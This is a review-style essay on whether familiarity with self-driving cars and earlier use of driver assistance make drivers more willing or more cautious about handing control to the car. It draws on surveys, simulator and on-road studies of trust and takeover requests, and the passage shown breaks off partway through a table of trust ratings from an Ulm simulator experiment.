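# How familiarity with self-driving cars and earlier experience of automation affect drivers' willingness to share control

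## Handing control to a car, and what counts as familiarity

Driving automation steers, accelerates and brakes a car in place of the driver. Nearly every private car that has it also has a steering wheel and pedals, so the driver chooses when to let the car drive. Drivers differ widely in this choice, and researchers have tried to explain why. Possible explanations include familiarity and prior experience. Familiarity is what a person already knows about self-driving vehicles, from having heard of them to understanding how they work. Prior experience is earlier use of automation, such as driver assistance in one's own car, a ride in a driverless taxi or a practised transfer of control in a simulator. Researchers disagree about how either affects willingness, meaning readiness to hand over control. Some of the disagreement is about drivers themselves, but some arises because what counts as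 handing over control varies between cars and what counts as familiarity varies between studies.

### What the driver has to do at each level

The car industry rates driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, on a scale that the standards body SAE International launched in 2014. Engineers define the levels by what the equipment can do, but for studying drivers' willingness to share control, it is more useful to describe them by what the person in the driver's seat still has to do.

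At Level 2 (partial automation), the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. According to the chart in PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from a public education campaign, drivers are still driving even if their feet are off the pedals and they are not steering. General Motors sells a Level 2 system, Super Cruise, on more than 20 models in North America. According to GM's *Everything you need to know about Super Cruise today* (2026), drivers on compatible roads may take their hands off the wheel but must pay attention and be ready to steer. The company plans to introduce a version in 2028 that lets drivers look away from the road.

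At Level 3, conditional automation, the car drives itself under set conditions and the driver may look away. The driver must still respond to a takeover request, the car's signal to resume driving. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes this duty in its chart *Levels of Automation* as being "available to take over upon request".

The usual textbook examples of Level 3 are now out of date. Mercedes introduced a system in 2022, and BMW followed in March 2024 with a 6,000-euro option that worked on motorways at up to 60 km/h, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*. Both companies have since backed away from it, and electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) reported that BMW would drop the system with the spring 2026 revision of its 7 Series. The better example for 2026 comes from China, where the industry ministry approved the country's first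 two Level 3 models in December 2025. One is a version of the Arcfox Alpha S that may drive itself at up to 80 km/h on designated roads in Beijing, according to China Daily (2025). A pilot fleet of these cars had covered more than 150,000 km by 16 October 2026, according to People's Daily Online's *Chinese smart cars accelerate from test track to commercial competition* (2026). Malay Mail (2025) reported that the makers planned to run the trials through their own ride-hailing units, so the cars are mainly used in those services rather than sold to the public. Few private drivers can have used Level 3, which is probably one reason so much research on it takes place in simulators.

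At Level 4 the car does all the driving within a limited area and nobody has to stand ready to take over. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis on this footing, and Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities with the service. A Waymo passenger never has control to hand over. The decision comes earlier, at the kerb, and it is a decision about whether to get in. (Level 5 would be the same thing on every road and in all conditions.)

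### One trip at Level 3

Suppose a driver joins a motorway, driving by hand. Once conditions are right for the car to drive itself, she hands over control by pressing a button, and the car holds its lane and its distance from the traffic ahead. She picks up a magazine. A few minutes later the car comes to roadworks, which it cannot handle, and it issues a takeover request, with a beep and a visual alert on the display. She puts the magazine down, looks up, works out what has changed, and takes back control by turning the wheel or pressing a pedal.

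The roadworks, the magazine and the beep come from *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025), a simulator study for Britain's Department for Transport. Each of its 97 participants went through eight such drives, with two to four minutes of automation before every request to take over. The regulation for automated lane keeping, the first type of self-driving feature approved in Britain, gives the driver 10 seconds to respond, but the researchers did not tell participants this. Many tried to take over quickly, but some needed longer than 10 seconds. Others took the wheel fast while still busy with a phone, and hardly anyone used the mirrors to work out what was happening around them. These were short simulator drives with nothing at stake, but they show that a driver at Level 3 accepts both that the car will drive and that she may have to take over at a moment she does not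 choose. A person could be quite happy to let the car drive and still be uneasy about having to take over like this.

Drivers also take back control when the car hasn't asked them to. *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023), a review of how trust forms and how to measure it, describes a driver's sense of control over automation as the expectation that the car will drive and that the driver can regain control "if required or desired". Studies of willingness to share control need to separate requested takebacks from voluntary ones. Drivers have no choice about a requested takeback, so it is almost no evidence of their willingness. Researchers can reasonably count a voluntary takeback at Level 3 as a decision to stop handing over control.

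Takeovers are harder to interpret at Level 2. The driver must step in unprompted whenever safety requires it, so a driver may take over out of diligence or out of dislike of the automation. Taking back control also doesn't guarantee safety. Malay Mail described a crash in China in March 2025 that killed three people in a Xiaomi SU7, seconds after the driver had taken over from its assisted-driving system.

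### Sharing control and trading it

In the motorway trip the driver and the car took turns, which engineers call traded control. Under shared control, both act on the same task at the same time. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew this distinction in 1978, and *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) applies it to cars. The paper's main example of shared control is a steering wheel that applies a guiding force. The driver feels the force and follows or resists it, and the car responds to the driver's force and the guiding force together. One car can combine both arrangements. A driver who uses this wheel with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the vehicle in front, shares control of the steering and trades control of the speed.

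Both designs are on the road, and both are Level 2. Between August 2023 and March 2024, Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues surveyed 1,260 American owners of partly automated cars for the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (*Design intent gets lost in translation*, 2024). At the time, the lane centring in Ford's and Nissan's systems stayed on while the driver steered within the lane, for instance to leave more room beside a lorry, so the driver and the car shared control. In Tesla's Autopilot and in Super Cruise, the same movement switched lane centring off and gave the steering back to the driver.

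De Winter and colleagues complain that even specialists write "shared control" for any arrangement in which the automation is imperfect and the human still matters. Much of what is called shared control is trading control, in which the driver and the car take turns driving. Researchers have also mostly studied trading. For example, one review that de Winter and colleagues cite gathered 129 experiments on how quickly drivers take over from a Level 3 car. The loose usage is now so common in work on drivers' willingness that avoiding it would be confusing. Here, as in most of those studies, "sharing control" means letting the car drive for part of a trip and driving the rest oneself.

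### Measures of familiarity

Researchers measure a person's familiarity with automation in at least six ways. The first three in the table below concern knowledge and the other three concern prior experience, though papers often call all six "familiarity".

| Measure | What the researcher records | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Whether the person has heard of self-driving vehicles | Whether the person knows anything more |
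| Self-rated knowledge | How much the person believes he or she knows | Whether the belief is right |
| Tested knowledge | Answers to questions that have a correct answer | Whether the person has any feel for how the car behaves |
| Owning driver assistance | Whether the person's car has, say, adaptive cruise control or lane centring | Whether the person switches it on |
| Having ridden | A past trip in a driverless vehicle | How the person would act with a wheel to hand over |
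| Practised transfer | Handing over and taking back control, on a road or in a simulator | Whether anything went wrong during the practice |

The two driver studies above treated familiarity very differently. Before the British simulator drives, participants answered a questionnaire about their familiarity with technology and their attitudes to automated driving. The researchers wanted a cross-section of British drivers, and nobody had to own an automated car. Mueller and colleagues wanted people who knew one system well, so they admitted only drivers who said they had it and used it at least sometimes. They then showed them a picture of an instrument panel, and respondents had to point to where the car displayed its set speed, whether it had detected a vehicle ahead, and whether it was helping to steer. A software engineer who has never driven a car with lane centring might score high on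 a question about technology in the first study but could not have entered the second. A Nissan owner with no interest in gadgets might score low on that question but qualify for the second study. If one study found that familiar people were more willing to share control and the other found that they were less willing, the results would not necessarily conflict.

The picture test also shows that self-reports can be unreliable. About as many people failed it (1,491) as passed, though all of them had said that they owned and used the system. Some of those who failed may have claimed a car they did not have to get into the survey, which is a persistent problem with online panels. But those who passed were often wrong about their cars too. Most owners in every group believed that their lane centring stayed on while they steered, which was false for the Tesla and GM owners. Many people whose systems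 required hands on the wheel thought that they could drive hands-free for extended periods. These drivers counted as familiar by ownership, use and a simple test, but a slightly harder test would have classed many of them as unfamiliar.

Ownership is also becoming a less precise measure. People's Daily Online reported that 70.5% of new passenger vehicles in China had Level 2 functions by July 2026. When most new cars have these functions, owning a car with them distinguishes drivers less and less, and depends more on when they last bought a car than on any interest in automation.

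Walker and colleagues argue against relying on hours or kilometres to measure familiarity. They would count the distinct situations in which a driver has been able to judge the car's behaviour. A driver who has watched the car follow a wide motorway bend a hundred times has seen only one situation, and so has a narrow idea of what the car can do. Counting situations seems right in principle but is hard in practice, because somebody has to decide what makes two situations different. Under this measure, a commuter with 20,000 automated kilometres on one road could rank as less experienced than somebody who has used the system for a month in rain, heavy traffic and roadworks.

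### Measures of willingness

Researchers measure willingness to hand over control in several ways. Some surveys ask people how far they agree that they would let a car drive them, while others ask whether they would buy or use such a car if they could. Both kinds of question are cheap to ask and can reach thousands of people, but respondents have to predict their own behaviour, often in a car they have never sat in. Researchers can also give drivers a working control and record what they choose at the wheel, as a team in Toronto did in a simulator, or measure the share of a trip that each driver spends in automation. These last two measures can give different results. A driver who turns the automation on once and cancels it after ten seconds has chosen to hand over control, but has spent almost none of the trip in automation.

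A general question also leaves each respondent to imagine the road. Mueller and colleagues avoided this by showing owners three videos filmed from a car like their own with the automation on. In one, the motorway was clear. In another, the car overtook a pickup and trailer travelling close to the line between the lanes, and in the third, the pickup first swerved in and out of its lane. After each video, the owners said whether they would steer and how many hands they would keep on the wheel. In all three scenes, Ford and Nissan owners were more likely than Tesla and GM owners to want to steer towards the side of the lane. They were also more likely to want their hands on the wheel, but only in the two scenes with the pickup.

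These are still answers to a video. They measure a wish to stay involved, which at Level 2 doesn't mean refusing the automation. Owners can stay involved and use the automation if their car's lane centring stays on while their hands are on the wheel.

### Trust, and why it is a different thing from willingness

Many studies measure trust alongside willingness, and some use trust as a substitute for measuring willingness. Trust is the attitude that the automation will do its job when the driver is vulnerable and cannot be certain. Walker and colleagues take the core of that definition from John Lee and Katrina See, and divide trust into layers by source.

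The bottom layer is dispositional trust, a person's general tendency to trust automation, which exists before any contact with a particular system and varies with age, sex, culture and personality. The next layer is initial learned trust, which a driver brings to the first trip from news reports, friends, manuals and advertising. The third is the trust that the driver updates while using the car. Walker and colleagues split this into situational trust, which applies to one moment (such as a particular bend in the rain), and dynamic learned trust, the more general attitude that builds up from such moments. The updating is a loop in which the driver relies on the car to a degree that fits a mental model of what it can do, watches what happens, and corrects the model.

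Familiarity from hearing or reading about self-driving cars can shape only the trust people start with, whereas experience of using automation feeds back into their trust. There is therefore no strong reason to expect the two to have the same effect, or even effects in the same direction.

An on-road study by Matthias Beggiato and colleagues, which Walker and colleagues use as their worked example, followed the loop in 15 drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control. The drivers read about the system in the owner's manual, then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first session, levelled off after the fifth and never fell much. More worryingly, limitations that they had read about but never met on the road dropped out of their mental models. The study is too small to settle how trust develops in general, and ten trips on one route is rather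 narrow experience by Walker and colleagues' own standard, although the drivers did meet different bends, speeds and weather. But the result gives reason to doubt that more use always gives drivers a more accurate picture of the system. Level 3 may make this worse, because a driver who is reading a magazine is not watching how the car copes. Walker and colleagues suggest that such activities can interfere with learning when to trust it.

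Trust is an attitude and handing over control is an act, and either can occur without the other. A driver may trust the automation but leave it off because she enjoys driving, or because it works only where she seldom goes. According to heise, BMW gave limited customer benefit and a lack of demand as reasons for dropping its Level 3 option. The option cost 6,000 euros and worked only up to 60 km/h, so buyers had reasons to turn it down even if they trusted it. A driver with little trust in the car may still hand over control out of curiosity, because an experimenter has asked, or because he trusts himself to catch the car's mistakes.

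Walker and colleagues want drivers to have calibrated trust, which matches what the system can do, and they criticise researchers who aim for as much trust as possible whatever the technology. Calibration can make drivers more willing to hand over control in some places and less willing in others. A driver who learns that the car is good on open motorway and poor at roadworks should hand over more often on the motorway and less often at roadworks, but the share of the trip spent in automation might not change. If so, a study that recorded only that share would report that experience had no effect.

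### Three views of what familiarity does

One view is that knowing about automation or having used it makes people more willing to hand over control, because they get used to it and see that it works. A second view is that people who learn how automation works also learn where it fails, which makes them more careful about when they let the car drive. A third is that familiarity itself has little effect, and any link with willingness arises because the people who read about automated cars, buy them and try them were already willing, or differ from other drivers in age, sex, education or class of driving licence.

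## The view that familiarity makes drivers more willing

In surveys by AAA, the American motoring organisation, most drivers say they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. Greg Brannon, AAA's director of automotive engineering, suggested that this fear had lasted because of publicity about accidents and "a fear of the unknown" (AAA, 2019). He added that drivers grow more comfortable the more they interact with driver assistance. People who think familiarity makes drivers more willing to share control would say the same of automation in general.

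On this view, a driver who has never used automation can only imagine what it is like, and bases much of that impression on news of crashes. Her first drive gives her direct experience, and usually nothing goes wrong. The car keeps its lane, slows for the traffic ahead and speeds up again. She comes to expect this and trusts the car more, so she turns the automation on more often and in more places, which gives her more uneventful trips to learn from. Walker and colleagues describe the same learning loop, but without the assumption that the driver's experiences are mostly good. That assumption probably holds for nearly every trip in a recent car on a clear motorway.

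Some evidence supports the separate steps. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Users' Understanding of Automated Vehicles and Perception to Improve Traffic Safety*, a national survey with focus groups and interviews, traced people's distrust to unfamiliarity and to a belief that current systems are unreliable. In AAA's *Consumer Sentiment on Automated Vehicles* (2020), 42% of Americans expected to feel safer in a self-driving car if they had first seen or tried a demonstration, and 72% if they could take over when something went wrong. Drivers at Level 2 and Level 3 already have that option, so they may need less persuading than passengers in a driverless taxi.

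The last step in this view is that drivers who are more comfortable with automation use it more. AAA's *Trust but Verify* describes a study of 30 drivers who had a car with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping for several weeks. They grew more comfortable with the systems, and they used them more when the motorway was less demanding.

### Exposure in the MAVA model

Nordhoff, Kyriakidis and colleagues (2019), in *A multi-level model on automated vehicle acceptance (MAVA)*, put exposure at the start of a general account of how people come to accept automated vehicles. They built the model from a review of 124 empirical studies. It has four stages:

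1. The person meets the idea or the vehicle, through friends, advertising, the news or a test ride, and either rejects it or becomes interested.
2. An interested person weighs it up. Usefulness, ease of use and safety come first, then enjoyment and what other people think, then wider benefits and risks such as pollution or lost jobs.
3. The person decides to use the vehicle, rejects it or stays undecided.
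4. The person uses it.

Age, sex, personality and travel habits can influence every stage, and people may skip stages or go through several at once. Nordhoff and colleagues propose this order and ask other researchers to test it.

Exposure comes first in the model because people cannot judge something they haven't encountered in some form. This order doesn't imply that exposure makes people favourable. Nordhoff and colleagues assume that the effect of experience depends on whether it was good or bad, though most of the results they collected linked experience to more favourable views. In one large international survey, people who used adaptive cruise control were willing to pay more for an automated car and were more comfortable with the idea of one without a steering wheel. In another study, people's worries about safety disappeared after a ride on an automated shuttle. In a third, however,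 experience had no significant influence on people's preferences.

According to the paper's abstract, only 6% of the studies examined exposure, by which Nordhoff and colleagues mean both knowledge and experience. But the paper's table puts the figure at 49 of 124 studies, or about 40%. The 6% appears to be exposure's share of all the entries in the table, where a study that looked at five factors counts five times. Researchers have therefore neglected exposure much less than the abstract suggests. They have neglected first-hand use, however, since most of the studies relied on what people had heard, read or learned from the researchers.

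MAVA also leaves out the cars most relevant to sharing control. It covers vehicles at Levels 4 and 5, which usually have no driver, and Nordhoff and colleagues explicitly exclude transitions of control at Levels 2 and 3. Unlike a shuttle passenger, a driver who shares control can change her mind every few minutes, so she has many more chances to learn from the car or give up on it.

### What owners trust

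A simple test of the view is to compare people who have automation in their cars with people who do not. AAA (2017) reported that drivers whose cars had semi-autonomous features were on average 75% more likely to trust the technology, and concluded that experience would most likely ease drivers' fears. The figure comes from a survey AAA published in *Three-Quarters of Americans “Afraid” to Ride in a Self-Driving Vehicle* (2016). FenderBender's *Most Consumers Still Uneasy About Self-Driving Cars* (2016) reports that the survey had 1,832 respondents.

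AAA compared how much drivers with and without a given feature trusted it. Automotive Fleet's *75% of U.S. Drivers Fear Self-Driving Cars* (2016) reported the results for three features. The last column below is calculated from those results.

| Feature | Trust among drivers who have it | Trust among drivers who do not | How much more likely owners are to trust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-departure warning or lane keeping | 84% | 50% | 68% |
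| Adaptive cruise control | 73% | 47% | 55% |
| Automatic emergency braking | 71% | 44% | 61% |

The three gaps are large, between 26 and 34 percentage points. In relative terms, all three are below 75%, so self-parking, the fourth feature AAA asked about, probably raises the average considerably.

Only some of this trust involves handing over control. A driver who switches on adaptive cruise control lets the car manage its speed, but a driver with automatic emergency braking hands over nothing and may never have felt it work. AAA asked about trust in a particular feature, so the 75% doesn't show whether owners would be more willing than other people to let a car do all the driving. Among drivers in general, 61% wanted at least one of the features in their next car, but only one in five would trust a car to drive itself.

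The difference between owners and non-owners appeared again three years later in AAA's January 2019 survey of 1,008 adults, published in *Three in Four Americans Remain Afraid of Fully Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019). Drivers who had lane keeping, adaptive cruise control, emergency braking or self-parking were about 68% more likely to trust the feature than drivers without it. In the same survey, 71% of people were afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car, compared with 63% before a series of widely reported accidents. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that in AAA's 2025 survey, six in ten drivers were still afraid and 13% would trust such a car. The difference between owners and non-owners is therefore repeatable, but most Americans are still not comfortable with a car that drives itself, even after a decade in which driver assistance became common.

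Neither survey followed people over time, so some owners may have trusted a feature before they bought it. Brannon himself has acknowledged that experience can also make drivers less willing. He told Consumer Reports that drivers may try the assistance features in their own cars and "feel they don't work consistently enough to replace a human driver".

The most recent national figures suggest that trust grows in the kind of automation people have encountered but does not extend much to other kinds. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports annual surveys of about 2,000 licensed drivers who said they had at least some understanding of the levels of automation. Over those years, trust in Level 2 rose while trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell. Level 2 was also the only level that a growing share of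 drivers said they would be most comfortable owning. Many drivers had become used to Level 2 because most newer cars in the United States now have both lane centring and adaptive cruise control, which together make up a Level 2 system.

Few people have had the same chance with driverless cars. In Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, only 5% of 1,280 residents surveyed had recently used a driverless ride service, according to *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026). Most people still know these cars from the news. The AAA Foundation suspects that coverage of robotaxis passing stopped school buses and driving through police scenes has raised doubts about driverless cars.

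The Foundation also compared the answers of 316 drivers who took part both early and late in the period. Of those who had first preferred no automation, 48.5% later chose some, mostly Level 2. Of those who had first preferred Level 5, 57.1% later chose a lower level. Some drift towards the middle would appear even if people answered partly at random, because those who start at either end of the scale can only move inwards. The changes therefore do not necessarily show that people were learning what they like. The Foundation also did not separate drivers who had Level 2 in their own cars from those who did not, so the trend fits the view but does not test it directly.

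### Before and after a first drive

Researchers can better judge cause and effect by questioning the same people before and after they use automation. Sisiopiku, Yang and colleagues (2023) did this with 101 drivers in Florida in *Examining the Impact of Age and Gender on Drivers’ Perceptions*. Each participant had five minutes to get used to a simulator built around a full car cab, then sat in the driver's seat for a ten-minute Level 4 automated drive through suburban streets at 15 to 35 mph. The researchers told participants not to take over. Before and after the visit, participants answered the same 28 questions on a scale from 0 to 100. One score, intention to use, combined items such as openness to automated vehicles, trust in them and feeling safe in one.

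| Group | People | Intention to use, before | Intention to use, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 56 | 68.8 | 73.8 | +5.0 |
| Men | 45 | 71.0 | 71.0 | 0.0 |
| Aged 18–39 | 34 | 70.6 | 72.6 | +2.0 |
| Aged 40–64 | 17 | 62.1 | 66.8 | +4.7 |
| Aged 65 and over | 50 | 71.9 | 74.4 | +2.6 |

The average rise across all 101 people was a little under 3 points, which is small compared with the differences between participants, whose scores were typically about 14 points from the average. But the rise followed only ten minutes of dull simulated driving. If familiarity makes drivers more willing, months of use should produce a larger one.

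Almost all of the rise came from women. The men's scores did not change, and the difference between the sexes was statistically significant. Women also came to see fewer obstacles to using automated vehicles. Their barriers score, where higher is better, rose by almost 9 points, while the men's rose by half a point.

The results by age are much less clear. Sisiopiku and colleagues conclude that older adults changed most, but the middle-aged group gained more points on every score. That group had only 17 people, and the researchers found no significant difference between the age groups when they compared the size of the changes directly. The older group's gain in intention to use was statistically significant and the middle-aged group's was not, but the older group was three times as large, which makes a change of the same size easier to detect.

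The main objection to studies like this one is that they usually have no control group. Sisiopiku and colleagues did not have a second set of drivers answer the questions before and after, say, an ordinary simulator drive, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the automation. People may answer differently the second time because they have thought about the subject, or because they have spent a pleasant hour with researchers who are clearly enthusiastic about it. The men's scores are some evidence against this, since repeating the questions should have moved them too, but the evidence is weak because men and women may respond differently to being studied.

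The participants were also volunteers, recruited through flyers, community groups and social media. Seven in ten had at least a bachelor's degree, and the average score was around 70 out of 100 before anyone used the simulator. People who dread automated cars are unlikely to volunteer, but it is hard to say which way this biases the result. Enthusiasts' scores have less room to rise, so the study could understate the effect of a first drive on an average driver. It could also overstate the effect, because a frightened driver might find ten minutes without control unpleasant and come out more opposed than before.

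Self-selection also affects evidence from real vehicles. AAA's 2019 release describes a driverless shuttle in Las Vegas whose passengers could fill in a survey after the ride. Many who did said they felt better about self-driving vehicles, but they had chosen both to board the shuttle and to answer the survey. Sisiopiku and colleagues cite a study of an automated shuttle in the same city, in which 153 riders were more positive than 236 non-riders. The non-riders provide a comparison group, but the riders had again chosen to ride.

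The view may still be right despite these weaknesses, because surveys of owners and before-and-after studies have different faults and both suggest that familiarity makes drivers more willing. But the before-and-after studies can't reliably show how large the effect is, and a rise of a few points on a questionnaire is small enough that participants' politeness could explain it.

### Why the quality of the drive matters

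The EU-funded L3Pilot project let several hundred people try Level 3 prototypes on European roads. Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2023), in *Does users’ experience and evaluation of level 3 automated driving functions predict …*, analysed questionnaires from 294 people who had tried a motorway system and 144 who had tried an urban one. Most motorway drives lasted 60 to 90 minutes. In these drives, participants handed control to the car and took it back themselves, usually with a professional safety driver beside them. In the urban tests, most participants sat in the passenger seat and imagined they were driving.

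Afterwards, participants said how far they agreed that they would use the system if their car had it, buy it, and use it on everyday trips. Lee and colleagues averaged the three answers into a measure of willingness. They first tested how well it was predicted by age, sex, familiarity with this type of system and, for motorway participants, whether they were safety drivers. These factors explained about 8% of the variation in willingness for the motorway system and 1% for the urban one. Adding what people thought of the drive raised these shares to 68% and 67%.

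How at ease people had felt and how useful they found the system predicted their willingness in both settings. The measure of ease combined safety, trust and comfort, and on the motorway it also included fun. Prior familiarity did not predict willingness in either setting. On the motorway, its coefficient in the first step of the analysis was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship, while the coefficient for feeling at ease in the second step was 0.37.

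Familiarity did not predict willingness in the first step of Lee and colleagues' analysis, before they added how at ease people felt in the car. It should have done so if ease were a mediator, meaning that familiarity makes people calmer and the calm makes them willing. A better defence of the view that familiarity matters is that everybody had just spent time in the car, and an hour on the motorway may matter so much more than what people knew beforehand that earlier differences no longer show. Lee and colleagues also measured familiarity with only one question. Their reported statistics imply that only about 121 of the 294 motorway participants were in the full analysis, presumably because the others had left questions blank.

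L3Pilot therefore supports the view less strongly than its size suggests. Lee and colleagues measured willingness only after the drive, so they cannot show that the drive raised it. The link between ease and willingness is also less impressive than the 68% figure suggests, because people who have just written that a drive was safe, comfortable and fun tend to write a few minutes later that they would do it again.

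Lee and colleagues cite two smaller road studies that measured attitudes before and after people experienced the automation. In one, people became more accepting of a Level 2 system after using it in real traffic. In the other, passengers in a Level 3 car trusted it more after the ride and rated it more useful and easier to use.

How a drive with automation goes depends heavily on the car. In *Driver acceptance of partial automation after a brief exposure*, Reagan, Cicchino and Kidd (2020) report on an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) study in which volunteers drove five production cars with Level 2 systems. Drivers were significantly more likely to agree that the automation improved the drive in one car, Vehicle A, than in the other four. They were also more likely to agree if they thought the system detected lane lines and moving vehicles consistently and steered smoothly.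 In every car but one, drivers trusted adaptive cruise control more than lane centring. Most of the moments of discomfort they noted involved lane centring that struggled with ordinary road features, such as hills and intersections.

The volunteers may well have liked automation more than most drivers, but that cannot easily explain why they preferred Vehicle A. The differences between cars also make the view more precise. Exposure increases willingness when the car performs well, which is the condition Nordhoff and colleagues attached to their model. Two drivers with the same hours of experience could differ in willingness because only one had a car that handled hills well.

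### When trust goes further than the car can

The effect of longer use is clearest in people who have had partial automation for weeks or years. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, analysed interviews with 99 users of Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta, which was a Level 2 system despite its name. The researchers searched the transcripts for passages in which drivers linked the car's steering, braking or acceleration to safety or trust.

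Many of the drivers had come to rely on the car. One said its automatic lane changes used to cut other drivers off but were now about as safe as his or her own. Another did not want to bother changing lanes and was content to "let the car do it". A third said the car handled motorway bends better than he or she did, and a fourth felt safer because he or she no longer had to watch the lane markings. Others felt safe only because they were ready to intervene, including one who almost always kept a foot on the accelerator in case the car braked suddenly. Drivers also reported feeling unsafe when the car braked or accelerated unexpectedly.

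The interviewers found these people through social media, and drivers who sign up to test unfinished software are not typical. Still, the remarks fit the proposed mechanism, in which trust grows as the car keeps doing its job. They also show how that trust can become a problem, although no driver admits in them to trusting the car too much. A Level 2 driver who leaves lane changes to the car, or stops paying attention to the lane, is relying on the car for something that is still the driver's job.

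The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2018) published a University of Iowa survey of people whose 2016 and 2017 cars had simpler systems. Among owners of blind-spot monitoring, 30% said they at least sometimes changed lanes without looking because they relied on the system. The survey also found that 29% at least occasionally felt comfortable doing other things while driving with adaptive cruise control.

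Drivers can come to rely on automation quickly. In IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, drivers used a Volvo with Pilot Assist, another Level 2 system, for a month. By the end, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement while using it as at the start. Once used to the lane centring, they were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. The 30 drivers in the AAA Foundation's study were also less attentive after some weeks, although they sensibly used the systems more where the driving was easy.

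This is good evidence that experience makes drivers more willing to share control. Drivers who take their hands off the wheel after a month are giving the car more of the task than they did on the first day, and the evidence comes from their behaviour on real roads rather than their predictions of it. The extra willingness may not be a good thing, though. Drivers learn from uneventful trips that the car usually copes, but they learn little about the situations in which it doesn't, because they haven't met them. Their trust can keep rising even after it exceeds what the system can do.

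A ride does not necessarily correct mistaken ideas either. Nordhoff (2020), in *User Acceptance of Automated Vehicles in Public Transport*, interviewed people who had just been on an automated shuttle. They liked the idea of using such shuttles to reach a station but had idealised expectations of what the technology could do, which Nordhoff thinks may have come from the media.

Carmakers can limit the danger without making drivers less willing to use the automation. Some Level 2 cars remind drivers to pay attention when they stop, and lock them out of the system if the reminders fail. In IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, some of the drivers who had received reminders found them annoying, but the vast majority thought they were helpful and made them feel safer using the system. A slim majority of the Tesla Autopilot and Super Cruise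 owners who had been locked out found it irritating. But after the researchers explained what lockouts were for, most people in the survey agreed that lockouts would make them feel safer.

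## The view that familiarity makes drivers more cautious

People who have never used an automated car often expect too much of it. Their ideas come from advertisements and news reports, which cover the imminent arrival of self-driving cars more than difficulties such as faded lane markings or tight bends. Psychologists use the term "perfect automation schema" for the belief that an automatic system will work almost flawlessly. People who think familiarity makes drivers more cautious argue that drivers give up this belief as they learn how the car works. A driver who learns that her car cannot steer through roadworks trusts it less there, takes back control earlier when she reaches them, and hesitates before handing over control on a road she doesn't know.

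On this view, a driver may lose trust even in a car that works as designed, because she has learned how much the design leaves to her. This is a stronger claim than that a bad drive puts people off, which supporters of the first view can also accept. If the driver trusted the car too much at first, as some Tesla owners seem to, losing some of that trust is a good thing.

The two views differ most clearly in their predictions about drivers who learn of a car's limits before they have any trouble with it. If drivers distrust automation because it is unfamiliar, learning its limits should leave their trust unchanged or raise it. If they start with inflated expectations, it should lower their trust.

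### A warning about takeover requests

In *Prior Familiarization With Takeover Requests Affects Drivers' Takeover Performance and Automation Trust* (2017), Hergeth, Lorenz and Krems, of BMW and Chemnitz University of Technology, prepared four groups of drivers differently for a simulated Level 3 car. One group learned nothing about takeover requests in advance, one received a description of them, one experienced them, and one had both. All the drivers then used the automation and had to take back control in two situations. They rated their trust in the automation before and after using it.

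Trust rose in every group after the drivers used the system. But the group that had learned nothing about takeover requests trusted the automation most, both before and after.

These results are compatible because one comparison is between the same drivers before and after a drive, and the other is between drivers who were warned and drivers who were not. Suppose, with invented figures, that drivers without a warning rate their trust at 60 out of 100 before the drive and 70 after it, while drivers with a warning go from 50 to 62. Both groups gain trust by using the car, but the warned drivers still finish 8 points lower, because the warning lowered their initial trust by 10 points and one drive closed only 2 points of that gap. A researcher who looked only at the change during the drive would correctly conclude that familiarity gained by using the car raises trust, and one who looked only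 at the gap between the groups would correctly conclude that familiarity gained from a warning lowers it.

The experiment avoids the self-selection in AAA's comparisons of people with and without driver assistance in their cars, because the researchers decided who got the warning. The gap is therefore unlikely to have arisen because sceptical people sought out information about the car's limits.

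It is harder to explain why the gap lasted. By the end, the drivers who had not been warned had been through two takeovers, so they knew that they sometimes had to take control. Perhaps their good first impression affected how they judged what came later. They may also have judged the car more favourably because it requested the takeovers in time, which the other drivers had expected it to do.

Preparation also helped drivers take back control, but mainly in the first situation, which makes sense because by the second every driver had already dealt with one request. The benefit still matters, since a driver's first real takeover request may come at 110 km/h with nobody there to explain it. According to Hergeth and colleagues, participants in most earlier simulator studies received training in takeover requests before any measurements. Those participants may therefore have trusted the automation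 less, and handled their first request better, than someone who buys a car and drives it without instruction.

Hergeth and colleagues measured trust and takeover performance, not willingness to hand over control. A driver who trusts the system slightly less may hand over control just as often. Their result also does not show that the lower trust was more accurate, since a warning can make people trust a system too little.

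### How long a loss of trust lasts

A loss of trust has less effect on drivers' willingness to share control if it disappears within minutes. Researchers at Ulm University in Germany tracked drivers' trust in two simulator experiments, pausing the drive after each automated overtaking manoeuvre so that drivers could rate it from 1 to 7.

In the first experiment, 31 participants with an average age of 24 played Tetris on a tablet while a Level 3 car drove them along a motorway. Each participant received two takeover requests. Between the requests, about half the participants, chosen at random, also experienced a malfunction in which the car stopped driving normally and went into a safe mode.

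| Event | Drivers | Trust before | Trust just after | Next rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First takeover request | No malfunction | 5.51 | 5.21 | 5.33 |
| First takeover request | Malfunction later | 5.53 | 5.35 | 5.69 |
| Malfunction | Malfunction | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| Second takeover request | No malfunction | 5.72 | 5.12 | 5.02 |
| Second takeover request | Malfunction earlier | 5.99 | 5.80 | 5.50 |

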